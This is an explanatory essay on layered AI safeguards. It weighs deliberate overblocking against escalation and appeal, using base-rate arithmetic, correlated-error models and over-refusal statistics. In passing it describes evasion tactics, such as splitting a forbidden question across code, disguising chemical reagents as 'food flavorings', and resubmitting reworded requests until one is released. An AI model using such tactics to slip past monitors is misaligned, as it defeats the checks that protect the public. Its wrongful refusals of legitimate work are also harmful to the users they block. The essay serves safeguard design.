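# Should first-line AI safeguards overblock and rely on downstream review?

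## The layers, their errors and the proposal

AI safeguards are the measures that the operator of an AI model takes to stop people from using it for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed practice among its member AI developers in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which covers training models to refuse, automated detection of harmful inputs and outputs, and limits on who may use which capability. Developers typically combine these measures in complementary layers.

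Every layer sometimes blocks harmless requests and lets harmful ones through, and the people who set it up can choose, within limits, which mistake it makes more often. Overblocking means accepting that a safeguard will stop many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get past it. An operator could overblock at the first layer, which screens all traffic, and rely on later review to correct the mistakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the layers are, how often they err and what the later review involves.

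### One request on its way through

A graduate student might ask a chatbot why her experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. Her request is dual use, because an answer could help either legitimate research or someone with worse aims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for one of the company's most capable models, lists this kind of troubleshooting among the help that the model's filters restrict.

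Her message first goes through an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller and faster AI model that only scores text for one kind of danger. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users of two of the company's models, explains that classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text that the student never typed can therefore trigger a flag. Some filters detect only the topic of a conversation, not whether a request is harmful. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then assesses the risk. A question about a respiratory virus would trigger the fast classifier whatever its purpose.

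If the filter lets the message through, the model itself answers or refuses. Developers train this behaviour into the model, and OpenAI tests it separately from the classifiers. On biology prompts, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at avoiding unsafe responses, but slightly worse at avoiding refusals of harmless requests. It responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe prompts, up from 94.3%, and refused 2.2% of the harmless ones, up from 1.1%. The prompts came from staged attacks, synthetic data and real conversations, so these figures are not rates for ordinary traffic.

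An output classifier then reads the model's answer, because a harmless-looking message can draw out a harmful response. Some attackers exploit this by scattering pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and asking the model to reassemble it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's own filters, found that reading the answer alone is not enough. Attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that could not see the question. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing. In staged attacks, serious breaches fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though two breaches are too few to support a firm conclusion.

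Human review comes last and has two queues. One is for finding misuse that the other layers missed. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a set level of risk may go to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a person. The other queue is for user complaints about harmless requests that the layers blocked. The student needs somebody to read her complaint, which she has to file herself. Anthropic gives users a feedback button for incorrect blocks and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers, which probably helps the next person with a similar question more than it helps her.

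### Two errors and a threshold

A wrongful block is a harmless request that a safeguard stops. A miss is a harmful request that it lets through. Engineers usually write "false positive" and "false negative", but which error each term refers to depends on what the system is looking for. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) discusses a system that decides whether somebody locked out of an account is its real owner. In that system, a "false positive" is a hacker who gets in, which is a miss.

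Changing a filter's threshold shifts it from one error towards the other. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a hate-speech classifier that scores each post between 0 and 1. The operator picks the score above which the system acts. With a high threshold, the system acts on few posts and is nearly always right about them, but it misses hateful posts that scored lower. A lower threshold catches more hateful posts but also more innocent ones.

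The table applies this to a million requests to an AI service, 100 of them harmful. The figures are invented, but they follow a pattern Bursztein describes. As one type of error gets closer to zero, each further reduction in it causes a larger increase in the other.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Misses | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 95 | 5 | 2,000 |
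| 0.5 | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 49,995 |

Lowering the blocking threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 15 more harmful requests, with about 100 extra wrongful blocks for each. Stopping the last harmful request adds about 40,000 wrongful blocks.

Where to stand on such a scale depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and Bursztein's two examples point in opposite directions. Gmail's engineers accepted missing 0.1% of spam to keep the share of good mail sent to the spam folder down to 0.05%. For account recovery, he recommends turning away some real owners rather than letting a thief in. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similarly cautious choice. The company's classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, and the company made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

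### Why most blocks are wrongful when harm is rare

In the table's row for a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, which most people would call accurate. Because there are only 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones, it stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the 10,098 requests it stops are therefore harmless.

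Both ways of putting it are true. The operator can say that 99% of harmless requests went through, and a critic can say that 99% of blocks were mistakes. The gap between the two comes from the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. If *h* is that share, *c* the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and *w* the share of harmless ones that it blocks, then

share of blocks that are correct = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*w*).

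When *h* is tiny, harmless traffic accounts for nearly all of the denominator. The filter in the example would have to block only about one in 10,000 harmless requests, a hundredth of its current rate, for even half of its blocks to be right.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki measured the effect on real detectors, which search the logs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a browser) for signs that an attacker has taken control. One of their detectors separated hijacked from normal sessions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC, the usual measure, is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random normal session; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At an attack rate of 2%, the detector still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. They also audited eleven published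 evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The problem hardly shows at such high rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models as monitors, corrects for this by assuming that 8% of cases are bad. Under that assumption, a case flagged by Qwen3-8B or Gemma3-27B, two of the models it covers, is more likely to be fine than bad.

Those base rates are far above the example's one in 10,000. Nobody knows the true rate for a public chatbot precisely, and it surely differs between topics, so the 99% illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any actual service.

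The example also spreads wrongful blocks evenly over harmless traffic, which real filters do not. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the proportion of normal sessions that resembled attacks, the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Virologists, and security engineers whose daily work looks like an intrusion in writing, run a high risk of being wrongly blocked, while someone asking for a soup recipe runs almost no risk from a biology filter.

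### What can follow a flag

Refusal is the simplest response to a flag, but not the only one. Anthropic refuses requests when its classifiers detect an attempt to extract a model's internal reasoning. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it also charges for requests in some categories that it refuses before the model has written anything. It limits this charge to categories where it reports the fewest wrongful blocks, but a user whose request is wrongly blocked in those categories still pays.

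Fallback is milder because the student still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, from a less capable model. On Claude Opus 5.5, a dual-use question in virology goes to Opus 5, and Anthropic shows a notice and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 5 until the user switches back, and it may fall back again as long as the original question remains in the conversation.

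The system can also escalate a flagged request by sending it to a slower, more accurate check before refusing anyone. In a month of tests on live traffic, the first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system escalated about 5.5% of requests (55,000 per million), and the whole system marked 0.05% (500 per million) for refusal. OpenAI does something similar in the middle of a reply for its higher-risk uses. If patterns in the model's internal activity suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen, runs a separate check, and then resumes or blocks the answer. A false alarm there causes a delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users before the launch that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, and that OpenAI expected more friction at first than it ultimately intended.

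At the account level, OpenAI may monitor use more closely, restrict access to certain capabilities, invite the owner to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. It can also move an account it rates as higher risk to a stricter setting, in which the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. If wrongly flagged harmless questions contributed to that rating, the model can then wrongly refuse the user's later requests.

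### Escalation and appeal

"Downstream review" can mean escalation or appeal. Escalation happens automatically for every flagged request, while the user waits a moment or notices nothing. It works as a confirmation rule, under which a second layer must agree before the system stops a request. Under an any-layer rule, one flag is enough. An appeal starts after the refusal has taken effect, when the user asks somebody to look at the block again. To do that, the user has to realise that a mistake has happened, find a channel and think the effort worthwhile.

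Older guidance on automated moderation also separates the two. Bursztein recommends manual review where a classifier is unsure and the stakes are high, and he lists appeals separately, as a "catch-up" mechanism for errors that have already happened. TSPA describes a system that removes posts scoring above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. It also calls appeals crucial because nearly every automated system has some known rate of error. Whether the middle queue counts as escalation depends on what happens to a post during review. The author loses nothing if the post stays up until a reviewer decides, but if the platform hides it first, the post has already been blocked and review only limits how long the block lasts.

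With an exemption, the operator vets a user in advance and lifts some blocks for that user, without waiting for a request to be wrongly blocked.

### The proposal as five premises

The case for overblocking at the first layer and relying on review rests on these claims:

1. A miss costs far more than a wrongful block.
2. The first layer cannot yet tell harmful requests from harmless ones well enough to keep both errors low.
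3. Wrongly blocked requests reach a reviewer.
4. The reviewer recognises the mistake.
5. The correction comes soon enough to matter to the person who made the request.

AI companies have stated the first two themselves. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies wide blocking on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic, and adds that precise and robust classifiers are not straightforward to build. Part of the difficulty is that the wording of a request often doesn't reveal who is doing the work or under what authorisation. According to Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity filters, that is the difference between a crime and a paid security test when someone writes code that exploits a software flaw.

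Harmful misses and imprecise filters are reasons to block widely. Review is supposed to make wide blocking tolerable by ensuring that most wrongly blocked requests are delayed rather than lost, but the premises about review mean different things depending on its form. With escalation, every flagged request goes to a second check, so the result depends mainly on how accurate that check is. With appeal, a request reaches a reviewer only if the user objects, and by then the student may have asked a colleague, switched to another service or dropped the question.

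## How errors combine when several layers can block

The graduate student's question about her virus goes through an input filter, the model itself, which is trained to be cautious, and an output classifier. Sometimes one layer will flag a request that another would allow. The operator has to decide in advance whether to block a request when any one layer flags it (the any-layer rule) or only when a second layer also flags it (the confirmation rule). With the same two classifiers, the choice between these rules can change the number of wrongful blocks a hundredfold.

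### The two rules worked through

This example again uses a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Layer A catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. Layer B catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. For now, the example assumes that the layers err independently, so a mistake by A on a request doesn't change the chance that B makes a mistake on it.

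Write *c*₁ and *w*₁ for the shares of harmful and harmless requests that A stops, and *c*₂ and *w*₂ for B's shares. Under the any-layer rule, a harmful request gets through only if both layers miss it, and a harmless one gets through only if both layers pass it. Independent chances multiply, so

miss rate = (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂)

wrongful-block rate = 1 − (1 − *w*₁) × (1 − *w*₂).

In the example, the miss rate is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 expected misses among the 100 harmful requests. That is one miss per 20 million total requests. The wrongful-block rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0595, so the layers wrongly block about 59,500 harmless requests.

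The confirmation rule turns this round. A harmless request stops only if both layers object to it wrongly, and a harmful one stops only if both layers catch it:

miss rate = 1 − *c*₁ × *c*₂

wrongful-block rate = *w*₁ × *w*₂.

That gives about 6 misses and about 500 wrongful blocks.

| Arrangement | Expected misses | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
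| B alone | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Any-layer rule | 0.05 | 59,494 | 0.2% |
| Confirmation rule | 5.95 | 500 | 16% |

Under the any-layer rule, misses become rare because both A and B must fail, but wrongful blocks become more common than at either layer alone because one mistake is enough. The total is nearly the sum of A's and B's wrongful blocks, and each further layer adds its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the any-layer formulas in this way, multiplying miss rates across as many as five safeguards and treating the wrongful blocks as the tradeoff.

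The last column of the table shows how much more strongly a block indicates a harmful request after a second layer confirms it. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) explain this effect with likelihood ratios in *Agentic Security*. A layer's likelihood ratio, *c*/*w*, is how many times more likely it is to stop a harmful request than a harmless one. A's ratio is about 20 and B's is 95. If the two layers are independent and must agree to block, their ratios multiply to about 1,880. But harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so about five in six blocks are still wrongful.

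Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tried both rules on a pair of monitors for models that read images as well as text. One monitor is a low-compute probe of the model's internal activity, and the other is a slower pass in which the model applies a safety rubric. In one test, the probe alone caught 40.3% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. When the slower pass had to confirm the probe's flags, wrongful flags fell to zero, but the catch rate fell to 16.9%. When either monitor could block, the pair caught 23.4%. That is less than the probe caught alone, which is possible only if the thresholds differed. The researchers had set them under a 5% cap on wrongful flags in calibration. Adding a second layer does not necessarily raise the catch rate when the operator holds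 wrongful blocks fixed.

### What a second layer can repair

Under the confirmation rule, B reads only the 50,094 requests that A has flagged. The whole benefit of this arrangement is that B releases about 49,500 harmless ones. The one harmful request that A let through never reaches B, so even a perfect B could not catch it. The arrangement therefore favors a sensitive first layer, even one that wrongly flags many requests, because B can correct A's wrongful flags but not its misses.

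When an early layer makes a confident error, later layers may never get the chance to correct it. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a pipeline called GuardChain from a list of forbidden patterns, a lightweight classifier based on word frequencies, and a small neural network that receives only the prompts on which the classifier has low confidence. On attacks of a kind absent from its training data, the classifier rarely had low confidence. It passed 72% of them with high confidence, so those never reached the network. When given every prompt, the same network caught 97.5% of the attacks.

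The case for a sensitive first layer depends on B being able to release what A blocks. If A's wrongful-block rate doubles to 10%, wrongful blocks rise by 500, to about 1,000, under the confirmation rule. Under the any-layer rule they rise by about 49,500, to 109,000, because B cannot reverse A's blocks. If an operator makes the first filter more sensitive and then adds a second filter that can only block, both changes increase wrongful blocks.

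Releasing a flagged request does little good if another layer can still refuse it. Real services mix the two rules. A slower model may have to confirm the input filter's flag, while the model answering the request and the output classifier can each stop it alone. If the confirmed pair is joined by a layer C that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests on its own, total wrongful blocks rise from 500 to about 10,500. Nearly all of them then come from C, so further improving the review of A's flags would hardly change what users experience.

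Requiring confirmation also lets more harmful requests through. Of the six expected misses in the example, A accounts for one and B for the other five, because B releases 5% of the harmful requests that A caught. A reviewer that can release requests therefore needs to be good at catching harmful requests as well as clearing harmless ones. The confirmation rule also gives attackers two ways to succeed, since they can either avoid being flagged by A or be flagged and then get B to release the request. Under the any-layer rule, they have to get the same request past both layers.

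### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) gives a general theory of how errors combine in organisations that accept or reject projects, when everyone who judges a project sometimes errs. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it approves to a higher bureau, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects goes to another firm, and one approval is enough.

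For an AI service, accepting a project corresponds to answering a request. A hierarchy is then the any-layer rule, since an answer needs every layer's approval, and a polyarchy is the confirmation rule, since a request that one layer rejects gets a second chance. In this theory, the superior in a hierarchy sees only what the lower level approved, so rejected requests are not escalated.

If each of two screens independently accepts a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. Sah and Stiglitz use this to prove that a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, wherever one draws the line between good and bad. With the same screens, a polyarchy therefore makes more wrongful acceptances and fewer wrongful rejections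 than a hierarchy.

Their proof also shows that the two systems treat a project differently only when its reviews are mixed, so the better system is the one that handles mixed reviews better. In the example, A and B would disagree about 59,000 harmless requests and 5.9 harmful ones, all of which the any-layer rule blocks and the confirmation rule allows. Blocking these requests is worthwhile only if missing a harmful one does at least 10,000 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one.

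So far the screens have had fixed error rates. Sah and Stiglitz then let each screen set how good a project must look to be approved, and find that screens in a polyarchy should set a stricter standard than screens in a hierarchy. A lower bureau in a hierarchy can approve a doubtful project because a higher bureau will check it, while a firm's approval in a polyarchy is final. The firms in their model each pursue their own profit, but under the same assumptions the result also holds for a single operator who sets one standard for both screens. Applied to AI safeguards, this means a layer should block more readily when its blocks get a second look than when its approvals do.

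This is the closest the theory comes to proving the overblocking proposal, but the support is limited. In the model, a good project loses nothing by being delayed until a second firm accepts it, and the screens make independent errors. Neither system is better in general. With fixed screens, the polyarchy does better when most projects are good. Once the standards adjust, a worked case with equal gains and losses shows the polyarchy doing better when most projects are bad instead.

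*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to *n* screens and any required number of approvals, and adds the cost of evaluation. The order of the layers can change that cost without changing the errors. B reads 50,094 requests if A goes first, while A reads only 10,094 if B goes first. If both read everything, as members of a committee do, each reads a million. The final decisions are the same in all three cases, so the best order depends on what each layer costs to run and how long it keeps users waiting.

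The extension also allows rules between the two extremes. If there are five independent layers, each as good as B, and any one can block, they wrongly block about 49,000 harmless requests. If at least two must flag a request to block it, wrongful blocks fall to about 980, and expected misses among the 100 harmful requests are still only 0.003. If all five must flag it, about 23 of the 100 get through. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the theory, finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. But the figures for the two-of-five rule depend heavily on the layers failing independently.

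### What happens when layers make the same mistakes

Suppose that B repeats A's mistake half the time and judges independently otherwise. B then confirms about 25,000 of A's 49,995 wrongful flags by repetition, and about 250 more (1% of the remainder) through its own errors. Wrongful blocks under the confirmation rule rise from 500 to about 25,200. B's likelihood ratio when it reviews A's flags drops from 95 to about 1.9, so its agreement is very weak evidence that a flag is correct.

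Testing B alone on ordinary traffic would reveal some of this. A layer that repeats half of A's wrongful flags must wrongly block about 3.5% of all harmless requests, since A's mistakes are part of that traffic. If B's rate on all harmless traffic is 1%, it blocks only 9,999 of those requests, so the two layers cannot both block more than that. That limit is still 20 times the number expected if the layers' errors were independent.

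Between independence and this ceiling, the result depends on the correlation *r* between the two layers' errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that both let an attack through. It holds equally for two layers that both block a harmless request:

joint error rate = *w*₁ × *w*₂ + *r* × √(*w*₁(1 − *w*₁) × *w*₂(1 − *w*₂)).

A correlation of only 0.1 between A's and B's errors gives about 2,670 wrongful blocks, more than five times the figure for independent errors. The product of two small rates is so small that even a slight overlap far exceeds it. Under the any-layer rule, overlap increases misses in the same way. If B repeats half of A's misses, expected misses rise from 0.05 to about 0.5 per million requests.

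Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap in safeguards for AI agents, which check each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before it runs. The test had 560 actions that a safeguard should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one of those judges was paired with a list of 174 fixed text patterns, both missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. Two AI judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the patterns plus a judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1.

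These are cases where both layers miss the same attack, which matter under the any-layer rule. The confirmation rule depends on how often both layers wrongly block the same harmless request, and that overlap could be larger or smaller. Misses overlap partly because attackers search for wording that passes both layers. Harmless users aren't trying to get blocked, so wrongful blocks lack this cause of overlap, though other causes remain.

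Two classifiers built on the same base model represent text in similar ways and tend to make the same mistakes. Noumi and colleagues conclude that two differently worded prompts to one model amount to a single detector with extra delay. They recommend a second stage that uses a different provider, reads a different kind of evidence, or applies a rule-based check. Yang's measurements support adding a rule-based check much more strongly than changing providers. Pairs that included a judge from a different company, DeepSeek, were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 independent layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs from one company.

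Other tasks give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure does not apply to a decision to block or allow, which has only one wrong answer, but the accuracy trend suggests that upgrading B may make its remaining errors more like A's, even as it makes fewer of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters.

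Training data can carry a mistake into both layers. If human labellers marked harmless questions about virus cultures as dangerous, every classifier that learns from those labels will tend to flag such questions, whatever its design.

A shared written policy has a stronger effect, because the layers are then meant to agree. For instance, a second classifier that faithfully applies the policy behind Anthropic's safety margin will work as intended when it confirms every one of those deliberate blocks. Only a second layer with a narrower policy, or with more information about the blocked requests, could release them.

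Some of the overlap in layers' errors comes from the requests themselves. A virologist's question that reads like a poisoner's is hard to judge for any layer that sees only the text, no matter who built it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on a model without safeguards and found a correlation of 0.62 between the harmful aims that succeeded in the first run and those that succeeded in the second. No pair of the seven safeguards they then tested clearly exceeded that level, which suggests that much of the apparent similarity between safeguards comes from the difficulty of the cases. Yang could not settle how large this share is, because his estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how he scored difficulty.

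Layers can also interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, although measurements of the individual layers had predicted 60%. A likely cause is that some safeguards alter the prompt or add text to it, so later ones check something other than what the user wrote. Overlap cannot explain the gap, because the total is smaller when layers block the same prompts.

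On this evidence, layers are least likely to make the same errors when they work differently or use different information. GuardChain's word-frequency classifier and its neural network shared only 23% of their errors on familiar material, although both had trained on jailbreak attempts. In the graduate student's case, the helpful facts are outside her message: what the model was about to answer, what she has asked before, and where she works. An output classifier or a check of her account can use some of these facts, while a second model that rereads the same message gets little new information. A person could use them too, although human reviewers often defer to the automated decision.

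A layer does not improve a stack just by being different from the others. On the pooled tests, Yang detected no correlation between the misses of the text patterns and those of the judges, but had too little data to establish independence. The patterns did not cover cloud services, and they missed 52.9% of dangerous cloud actions. Adding cloud patterns cut the pattern list's own miss rate by a fifth but did not improve a stack of three judges, because the judges already caught every case the new patterns gained. Under the any-layer rule, adding a weak layer cannot reduce the share of dangerous actions caught. But if the original list had been able to release blocked actions, it would have let through about half of the dangerous cloud actions that a judge had stopped.

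## When later review justifies a lower threshold

Later review can reduce the harm from wrongful blocks, which gives an operator a reason to block more requests. An automatic second check can reduce that harm enough to justify a much lower threshold, but an appeal process that few people use barely reduces it.

### The rule without review

Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, given everything the filter can see. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *W* the cost of a wrongful block. Answering the request costs *pM* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*W*. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

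*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) analyses the general form of this problem, making decisions when different errors carry different penalties. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block (*M* = 1,000 and *W* = 1), the operator should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Among requests right at that threshold, the filter blocks 1,000 harmless ones for each harmful one, and the harm from those wrongful blocks equals the harm it prevents.

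A classifier's score can differ from *p*. In the invented example of a million requests, fewer than 5% of those scoring above 0.7 were harmful. The operator can still apply the rule by comparing the extra wrongful blocks with the extra harmful requests stopped each time the threshold is lowered. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 100 wrongful blocks per extra harmful request stopped, which is worthwhile if *M* is 1,000. Lowering it further to 0.5 adds about 2,000 wrongful blocks per extra harmful request stopped, which is not worthwhile at that value of *M*.

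Lowering a single classifier's threshold never makes it catch less harm, but a model that refuses more than another may catch less. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Some models refuse a lot because they are bad at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and their wrongful blocks prevent no harm.

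### Adding review to the calculation

Suppose that a share *a* of wrongful blocks reaches a reviewer, who corrects a share *c* of them. (In the earlier formulas, *c* stood for the share of harmful requests caught.) A correction comes late, so a share *d* of the user's loss remains. Each review costs *k*, in the same units as *W*. The average cost of a wrongful block is then

*W*′ = *W*[1 − *ac*(1 − *d*)] + *ak*,

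and the operator should block when *p* > *W*′ / (*W*′ + *M*).

The table compares an appeal process with an automatic second check, again using *M* = 1,000 and *W* = 1 and assuming that reviews cost nothing. The inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any service.

| | No review | Appeals | Automatic second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks that reach review (*a*) | none | 5% | 100% |
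| Share of those corrected (*c*) | – | 60% | 95% |
| Loss remaining after correction (*d*) | – | 50% | 2% |
| Cost of a wrongful block (*W*′) | 1 | 0.985 | 0.069 |
| Block if the chance of harm exceeds | 0.100% | 0.098% | 0.007% |

Appeals undo 5% × 60% × 50%, or 1.5%, of the harm from wrongful blocks, so the threshold hardly moves. The second check undoes 93.1%, and the threshold falls about fourteenfold. In the invented example, the step from 0.7 to 0.5 then causes the equivalent of 138 uncorrected wrongful blocks per extra harmful request stopped, well under *M*. With appeals instead, it still causes about 1,970. The last step, from 0.5 to 0.3, causes about 2,760 even with the second check, which is too many.

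In the appeals case, neither better reviewers nor more appeals would be enough alone to justify a much lower threshold. If reviewers corrected every appealed block instantly, *W*′ would still be 0.95, because 95% of wrongly blocked users never appealed. If everyone appealed, but the reviewers and the delay stayed the same, *W*′ would be 0.7. The second check is less useful if it repeats the first layer's mistakes. If it therefore clears only half of the harmless requests, *W*′ rises to 0.51 and the threshold falls by half instead of fourteenfold.

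The cost of reviews can cancel the gain. Under the appeals assumptions, a review recovers 0.3*W* on average, so any review that costs more than that increases the total loss from wrongful blocks. At *k* = 0.5, for example, *W*′ is 1.01. The automatic check can bear a higher review cost before its gain disappears, but even *k* = 0.05 reduces the drop in the threshold from fourteenfold to about eightfold.

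So when few people appeal, the case for overblocking depends only on *M* and *W*. An operator may have other reasons to offer appeals, such as fairness to the people who use them, but adding an appeal process will almost never justify blocking a kind of request that it would otherwise be a mistake to block.

### Reviewers who release harmful requests

The calculation has so far assumed that review only ever corrects wrongful blocks. Real reviewers also release some requests that the filter was right to stop. Let *b* be the share of blocked harmful requests that reach review, and *e* the share of those that the reviewer releases. Blocking a harmful request is then worth less than *M*:

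*M*′ = *M*(1 − *be*) − *bk*,

and *M*′ replaces *M* in the rule. If the automatic check sees every flagged request and releases 5% of the harmful ones, *M*′ is 950. The threshold for flagging a request rises only from 0.0069% to 0.0073%.

The larger effect is on requests that the operator would otherwise have refused for good. Sending such a request to the check saves *W* − *W*′ if it is harmless, but risks *eM* if it is harmful. The check is better than a final refusal only when

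*p* / (1 − *p*) < (*W* − *W*′) / (*eM*).

With the figures above, that means a chance of harm below about 1.8%. The operator should answer requests below 0.007%, send those between 0.007% and 1.8% to the second check, and refuse the rest without a second check. This assumes the check is equally accurate on mildly and highly suspicious requests. That is probably too generous, since the harmful requests that look most innocent are the easiest to release by mistake.

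A more serious danger lowers both limits. If *M* is 100,000, the operator should start sending requests to review at about 0.00007% and refuse them outright above roughly 0.02%. Many requests that would have been reviewed at the lower *M* are now refused with no review, so a very high *M* supports overblocking more clearly than relying on review.

Appeals do badly on this test. Suppose that everyone with a harmful purpose appeals, that reviewers release 5% of their requests, and that 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal, as before. An appeal process then does more good than harm only for requests with less than a 0.03% chance of being harmful, which the operator should not be blocking in the first place. Appeals would break even at the 0.1% threshold only if reviewers released no more than 1.5% of the harmful requests. Repeated attempts make this harder, because someone who can submit ten differently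 worded requests, each with an independent 5% chance of release, gets at least one through 40% of the time.

### When the queue fills up

Treating *a*, *c* and *d* as fixed also ignores the number of reviewers. Suppose the invented service receives its million requests every day and has enough reviewers to decide 600 appeals a day. At a threshold of 0.5, about 10,000 wrongful blocks lead to 500 appeals, and the reviewers keep up. At 0.3, about 50,000 wrongful blocks lead to 2,500 appeals, and the backlog grows by 1,900 a day. After a week, 13,300 people are waiting, and their appeals will take more than three weeks to clear, so *d* is close to 1 for most of them.

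The operator could keep the wait short by turning appeals away, but then only 1.2% of wrongful blocks would reach a reviewer. Either way, the staff can recover the equivalent of at most 180 wrongful blocks a day (600 × 60% × 50%), however many the filter produces. Once they are fully occupied, each additional wrongful block counts at the full *W*, plus whatever delay it causes other people. An operator who uses the average *W*′ from quieter days will therefore set the threshold too low. If the reviewers hurry, *c* is also likely to fall and *e* to rise.

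*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for social media. In the second quarter of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and had about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. In the paper's model, an algorithm decides whether to keep or remove each post and whether to queue it for human review. Each post in the queue delays the ones behind it. Sending all posts within a fixed band of scores to human review, as in TSPA's example, can overwhelm reviewers at busy times and leave them underused at quiet times.

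They propose sending a post to review only if the expected loss from relying on the algorithm's guess exceeds the loss from the delay, which the system estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that this rule's average excess loss, compared with a benchmark that has the same review capacity, grows with the square root of the time a post stays in circulation. They also prove that using only the algorithm or only the reviewers makes the excess loss grow at least in direct proportion to that time.

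The result assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so it doesn't cover wrongful releases. It does imply that how widely a first layer should block depends on how busy the reviewers are, whether they are people or a second model with limited computing power. If the filter keeps sending requests to a full queue, its provisional blocks become final in practice.

### Shavell's case for appeals

The arithmetic makes appeals look weak mainly because *a* is small. A well-known argument in the economics of law holds that a small number of appeals can be a strength. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why a society might fund appeals instead of spending the same money on better trials. It argues that litigants often know when a court has made a mistake. If the people who lost wrongly are the ones who appeal, the higher court rehears only a subset of cases,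 most of them containing errors, whereas better trials would cost more in every case.

The loser, rather than the higher court, has the right to start an appeal because the court would have to study a case before knowing whether it deserved another look. For AI safeguards, this argument applies to user appeals but not to automatic escalation, because escalation selects requests by the first layer's score, while an appeal can add information that only the user has.

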